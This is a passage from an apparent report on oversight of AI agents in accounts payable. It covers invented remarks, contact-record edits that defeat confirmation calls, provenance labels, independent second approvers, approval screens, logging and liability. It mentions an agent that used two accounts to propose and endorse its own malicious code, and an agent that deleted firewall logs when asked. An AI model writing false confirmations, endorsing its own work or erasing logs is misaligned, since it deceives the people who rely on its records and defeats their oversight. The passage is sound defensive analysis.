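The published designs mostly stop short of that. Costa and colleagues treat an agent's answers to its user as inconsequential by default, although they explain how a company could check those too. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of approval screens to future work. They expect that showing the labels and the data's origin would help people make informed decisions, but they did not test this. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's memory, comes closest. Its labels distinguish what the user typed, what came from an untrusted source and what the user has confirmed, and it keeps a transcript of displayed content that an attacker could have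 influenced. But its guarantees assume that the display is faithful, and the clerk would need to know whether it is.

In an ordinary office, the label would probably be lost when the assistant saved its remark, because a remarks field usually holds only text. To keep the label, the database would need a place to store it, and the payment screen would have to show it. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose as a general principle that information should not become more trusted just because it moves from one agent to another. The same ought to hold when it moves from an agent to a person. The clerk's screen breaks this principle because it does not distinguish remarks from the company's own records.

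A useful label would be specific. Beside the remark "supplier has confirmed the new account", the screen might show that the payables assistant wrote it, that its only source for the account number was the invoice, and that no employee has recorded a call with the supplier. The clerk would then have good reason to stop. A label that read only "untrusted" would help much less, because every remark concerns an outside invoice and would carry the same warning, which she would soon ignore. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* notes that strict labelling often spreads the untrusted label too widely. Labelling each field separately reduces the problem, but *Causality Laundering* points out that this works only if whoever sets up the system gives each field a meaningful label.

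Even a specific label would have gaps. Siu and colleagues distinguish between where an agent's inputs came from and which input led to a particular action. Software can often record the first, but the second has to be inferred from the model's workings, and they do not assume that anyone can do this perfectly. If the assistant reads nine documents and writes one sentence, the label can list all nine without showing which, if any, supports the sentence.

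An invented remark is the hardest case. Suppose the assistant reads only the supplier database, which is trusted, and then invents a remark that someone phoned the supplier. The rule for combining labels marks the remark as trusted because all the inputs were. Kolluri and colleagues say that their method does not address hallucinations, and that it can replace human approval as a defence against attacks but not in general. A company could avoid this false reassurance by never giving a trusted label to a statement written by a language model, whatever the model had read.

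It could also make the label binding, so that the outcome does not depend on the clerk noticing it. The payment system would refuse any account number without the label "confirmed by a named employee", and no agent would have permission to apply that label. This is Clark and Wilson's approved procedure again, with the label as one of its tests. The label's reliability would then depend on how the employee checked the number before confirming it.

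## Confirming a record before acting, and tracing the cause afterwards

An employee who confirms a new account number has to get the answer from somewhere. If the purchasing officer gets it from the invoice, the assistant's proposal or an email the assistant filed, she is only reading the same claim again. Her confirmation is independent if the agent can change none of these:

- the source, meaning the person or record that supplies the answer
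- the channel that carries the question and the answer
- the contact details she uses to reach the source

Any one of them can spoil the check. She might find a confirming email that the assistant put in the supplier's file after confusing two companies. She might write to the right person at the supplier but read only the assistant's summary of the reply. Or she might phone a number that the assistant copied from a thief's invoice.

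"Can change" here refers to the agent's authority, which includes what it can get others to do as well as what its own permissions allow. If the assistant can't edit the contact list but can get another agent to edit it, the numbers on that list are not independent of the assistant.

### Calling a number already on file

Suppose again that the supplier's account on file ends in 2650, the £38,400 invoice asks for payment to one ending in 8093, and the assistant has written that the supplier confirmed the change. An independent confirmation could go like this:

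1. The payment system holds the invoice because the account numbers differ.
2. The purchasing officer takes the supplier's phone number from the signed contract, which sits in an archive that no agent can write to. She ignores any number on the invoice or in the remarks.
3. She makes the call herself, because someone who rings her to confirm the change could be anyone.
4. She asks which account the supplier uses, without mentioning 8093. If she read the number out, a busy person might simply agree.
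5. The supplier gives the account ending in 2650 and says it has not changed banks.
6. She rejects the change and records the call, including the number she dialled, where she found it and whom she spoke to.

Now suppose that three weeks earlier an email in the supplier's name announced a new phone number, and the assistant updated the contact record. The company let the assistant make such updates because phone numbers seemed harmless. This time the officer takes the number from the contact record and reaches the thief, who gives her the account ending in 8093. She has called the number on file, as her instructions require, and the company now has a phone confirmation from a named employee. That would probably satisfy the finance manager and later the auditor.

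A company should therefore protect suppliers' contact details as strictly as their bank details. Keeping earlier versions also helps, because the officer can then see that the number changed recently and call the old one.

Even a properly independent call can give a wrong answer. If a thief has altered the supplier's own billing system, the person who answers may read out the thief's account number in good faith. For very large payments, the company could also ask its bank whether the account is in the supplier's name.

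### Fraud by altered payment instructions

Criminals were deceiving accounts departments with altered payment instructions long before companies had AI agents. In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates a trusted email account and uses it to redirect a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, gives these figures:

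| Year | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |

The average for 2025 is about $123,000 per complaint.

In a similar fraud in Baltimore, a fraudster submitted a fake supplier contact form through the city's Workday software in December 2024, according to CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds*. Employees in accounts payable later changed the supplier's bank details, and $1.52 million went to the wrong place. The city recovered $721,236. Changing the contact on file can help a thief get past a confirmation call, because the new contact may be the person who answers it.

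The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) recommends using secondary channels or two-factor authentication to verify requests to change account information. Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* advises calling a known, verified number, never one from the message.

These losses show that authorised employees pay large sums relying on false account details. They are not evidence about agents, because they come from criminals who deceived people and are counted whether or not the victim used an AI system. The FBI also labels 22,364 of the 2025 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, but these figures concern criminals' use of AI, not agents that write false records inside a victim's office.

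The advice also applies to agents, with one important change. Trusting the number on file was reasonable when the main danger was a stranger's email. If an agent can edit the file, the company has to make sure the agent can't change the number before relying on it.

### Why a second approver may achieve little

Many companies would respond to a loss like this by requiring a second signature. The 1 − *vd* model shows when that helps. A reviewer who checks one record in five misses 82% of false records if the checks work 90% of the time. With a second reviewer, the chance that both miss one is:

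P(both miss) = (1 − *vd*) × *m*

where *m* is the chance that the second reviewer misses a false record the first has already missed. If the two work independently and are equally careful, *m* is 0.82 and they miss about 67% between them. If the second reviewer sees only the same altered screen, he will accept nearly everything that the first accepted. Then *m* is close to 1 and the figure stays near 82%.

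| Arrangement | Chance that the company acts on a false record |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, who checks one record in five | 0.82 |
| Two such reviewers, working independently | 0.67 |
| Two reviewers, the second seeing only the same altered screen | About 0.82 |
| Two independent reviewers, who each check one record in ten | 0.83 |
| One reviewer, who calls an unaltered number about every new account | 0.10 |
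| The same reviewer, calling a number the thief supplied | About 1 |

The fourth row allows for the likelihood that two approvers will each check less because the other is there. If both halve their checking, the company is slightly worse off than with one approver. By the same calculation, it would take twelve independent reviewers of the first kind to match one who calls an unaltered phone number about every new account. This assumes the call works 90% of the time, which may be optimistic, but calling would still come out ahead if that estimate were considerably too high.

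Agents that check other agents can share their weaknesses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Another agent may well catch a random slip, such as two digits in the wrong order. But if both agents read the same forged invoice, they may make the same mistake, especially if they run on the same model.

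In *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026), Zain Javed, chief technology officer of the security firm Citation Cyber, recommends that the second approver be genuinely separate from whoever made the request, and that staff slow down when a request arrives with supporting evidence. In the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, the same agent controlled both the account that proposed the malicious code and one that endorsed it.

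A second approver helps most when he has different evidence from the first. In the payables office, the clerk could compare the invoice with the order while the purchasing officer calls the supplier. The manager who approves the change should check the officer's record of the call rather than the assistant's remark.

### What an approval screen should show

A reviewer who has to rely on a screen needs to see where the information came from and what will happen next. For the change of account, the screen could show:

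| Item | What the finance manager sees |
|---|---|
| Original source | The invoice itself, with the account number highlighted |
| Change from the previous value | Account ending 2650, in use for three years, becomes 8093 |
| Who or what made the change | Proposed by the payables assistant. No employee has recorded a call to the supplier |
| Consequence of approving | £38,400 goes to the new account today, and later invoices will use it too |

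Ordinary software should fill in these items from the company's records. If the assistant supplied them, the manager would be checking the assistant's claim against its own account of the evidence.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, with extras such as a confidence score. Keeping requests short is sensible, because few people will read a long log sixty times a day. The confidence score is more doubtful, because if it comes from the assistant, a high score beside a false remark gives the manager another reason to believe the remark.

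The framework also describes Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, which explains complex commands in plain language before a user approves them. For example, it explains that a backup command will leave the original database unchanged. This helps users who can't read the command, if the explanation is right. IMDA does not report testing whether the explanations lead users to reject more bad commands.

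The closest test of the screen proposed here is the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, although it did not involve a changed bank account. The fullest display in that experiment cut approvals of bad requests by more than half. It included a log from an independent recorder and a statement of the combined effect, which roughly correspond to the source and consequence described above. A poorly designed screen could also mislead people. In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a green tick beside an unsupported claim seemed to make people more confident in their mistakes.

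Companies can also monitor the reviewers who approve an agent's actions. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or modify those actions and how long they take, since few rejections and fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping, though they may equally indicate an accurate agent and an experienced reviewer. A more direct method would be to put a few proposals known to be false in the queue, with a safeguard that stops any real payment, and count how many the reviewers catch.

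IMDA adds that companies can require a written justification for high-risk approvals. The manager could satisfy this by copying the assistant's remark, so the form should require something the assistant can't supply, such as a link to the officer's call record.

### Choosing which records to check

Calling suppliers only about invoices that give a new account for payment would limit the delay to the office. If each call costs £10 of staff time and one invoice in 50 gives a new account, these calls would cost about £12 a day. Calling about all of the clerk's 60 daily invoices would cost £600 a day, and suppliers would soon tire of it.

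The six agencies recommend classifying agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. For the payables office, a simple version could use the size of the loss and how easily the company can undo it:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss | Log the change and review a sample later. Example: a remark about a delivery date | One person approves after seeing the source. Example: a small payment to an account already on file |
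| Large loss | A second person approves, and the company can reverse the decision the next day. Example: suspending a supplier | Independent confirmation, then approval by a second person. Example: a new bank account |

The company should classify a remark about a bank account by the payment it may lead to, not by how easily someone can delete the remark.

A limit based only on invoice size would also be easy to get around. If the company calls suppliers only about invoices over £5,000, a thief can send eight for £4,800 each and still collect £38,400. Requiring a call for any new account number, however small the invoice, is safer because every later payment may go to the same account.

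Whether a payment can be reversed depends partly on how soon someone tries. IMDA lists payments among irreversible actions, but in 2025 an FBI team got banks to freeze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 incidents. That is 58% of the money, but it is not a general recovery rate, because it covers only cases that reached the team, and these were of several kinds. The FBI stresses that victims must contact their bank immediately. A company can gain some time by holding the first payment to any new account for a day, which costs much less than trying to get the money back.

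Sometimes nobody at the supplier will answer the call. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when the approval process fails, for example because the supervisor is unreachable. The same rule would suit an unanswered call, although a supplier that really has changed banks may then have to wait for its money.

### Working back from a valid payment

When a false record gets through anyway, the investigator starts with a valid payment in the clerk's name. To find the agent's part, the investigator needs records that answer several further questions:

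| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| What was on the clerk's screen? | Earlier versions of each field, and a saved copy of any summary or answer the agent gave her |
| Who or what wrote it? | A write log with a separate identity for each agent, and the name of whoever gave it the task |
| What had the agent read? | Every tool call, with the result it returned |
| Had anyone checked the claim? | The call record, including the number dialled and where it came from |

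In the payables office, an investigator might start with the payment entry, which includes the version numbers of the supplier record and the remark that were on the screen at 2:10 p.m. The remark's history shows that the assistant wrote it at 9:42 a.m. The tool log shows that the assistant had opened the invoice and one email, and the email came from a company with a similar name. The investigator now has good evidence of a mix-up and can search for every other remark that relied on the same email.

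The saved copy of the summary is easy to overlook. An agent with read-only access leaves no entries in a write log, so if it misleads the clerk in a chat that nobody saves, investigators can trace the action to her but not to what the agent told her.

Most logging standards for agents would not link the remark to the payment. Dantuluri and Sundi require a tamper-evident log that connects every privileged action to a delegation chain, which records who passed authority to whom. None of the four agent frameworks and specifications they examined provides this by default. Even a complete log of this kind would miss the assistant's role here, because the assistant never delegated the payment to the clerk. The version numbers in the payment entry connect the payment to the remark.

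The six agencies warn that logs from several agents can be fragmented, repetitive and very large. They recommend a unified log of exchanges between agents that also records the tools each agent used and the information it retrieved. They also recommend denying agents write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. They illustrate the risk with a scenario in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

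Logs can show that the remark was on the screen, but not that the clerk read it or relied on it. The investigator could compare how often she queried new accounts with and without such a remark, though a small office may have too few cases for this to show much. The agent's written reasoning is also limited evidence of why it wrote the remark. IMDA cautions that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent did.

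### Sharing responsibility

Current guidance spreads responsibility for the loss beyond the clerk whose name is on the payment entry. IMDA holds that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. In IMDA's illustration of roles within a company, senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may reach. Product teams handle testing, monitoring and user education, security teams set the protections, and users must follow the company's policies and report problems.

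The right division in the payables office depends on what each party could have prevented:

- If the company required a call about every new account and gave the clerk time to make it, she is responsible for skipping it.
- If the company had no such rule, and its screen showed the assistant's remark as though it were a company record, most of the responsibility belongs to the company. She lacked the information she needed to oversee the assistant.
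- If the developer added a write function to a tool it had sold as read-only and didn't tell the company, the developer shares the responsibility. The company may still have to explain why its credential allowed the edit.

Blaming the clerk in the second case for something she had no way to see would not make her better at seeing it, and might discourage her from reporting the next mistake. Some managers will still worry that excusing her would encourage carelessness. The six agencies refer investigators to Causal Analysis using System Theory, which looks for causes in the whole system of people, software and procedures.

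Companies can settle some of this before anything goes wrong. The six agencies tell them to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. IMDA advises them to set out each party's obligations in contracts with outside providers, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. A useful contract for the payables assistant would require notice of any new function and access to the tool logs after an incident. Both documents are guidance, not law, so who finally bears the £38,400 would depend on the contracts and national law.

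Responsibility is harder to assign when the false information comes from another company's agent. A supplier's billing agent might send a wrong account number that the payables assistant accurately repeats. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between organisations' agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address. The payables office can't inspect the supplier's agent or read its logs, but it can phone a person at the supplier before it pays.
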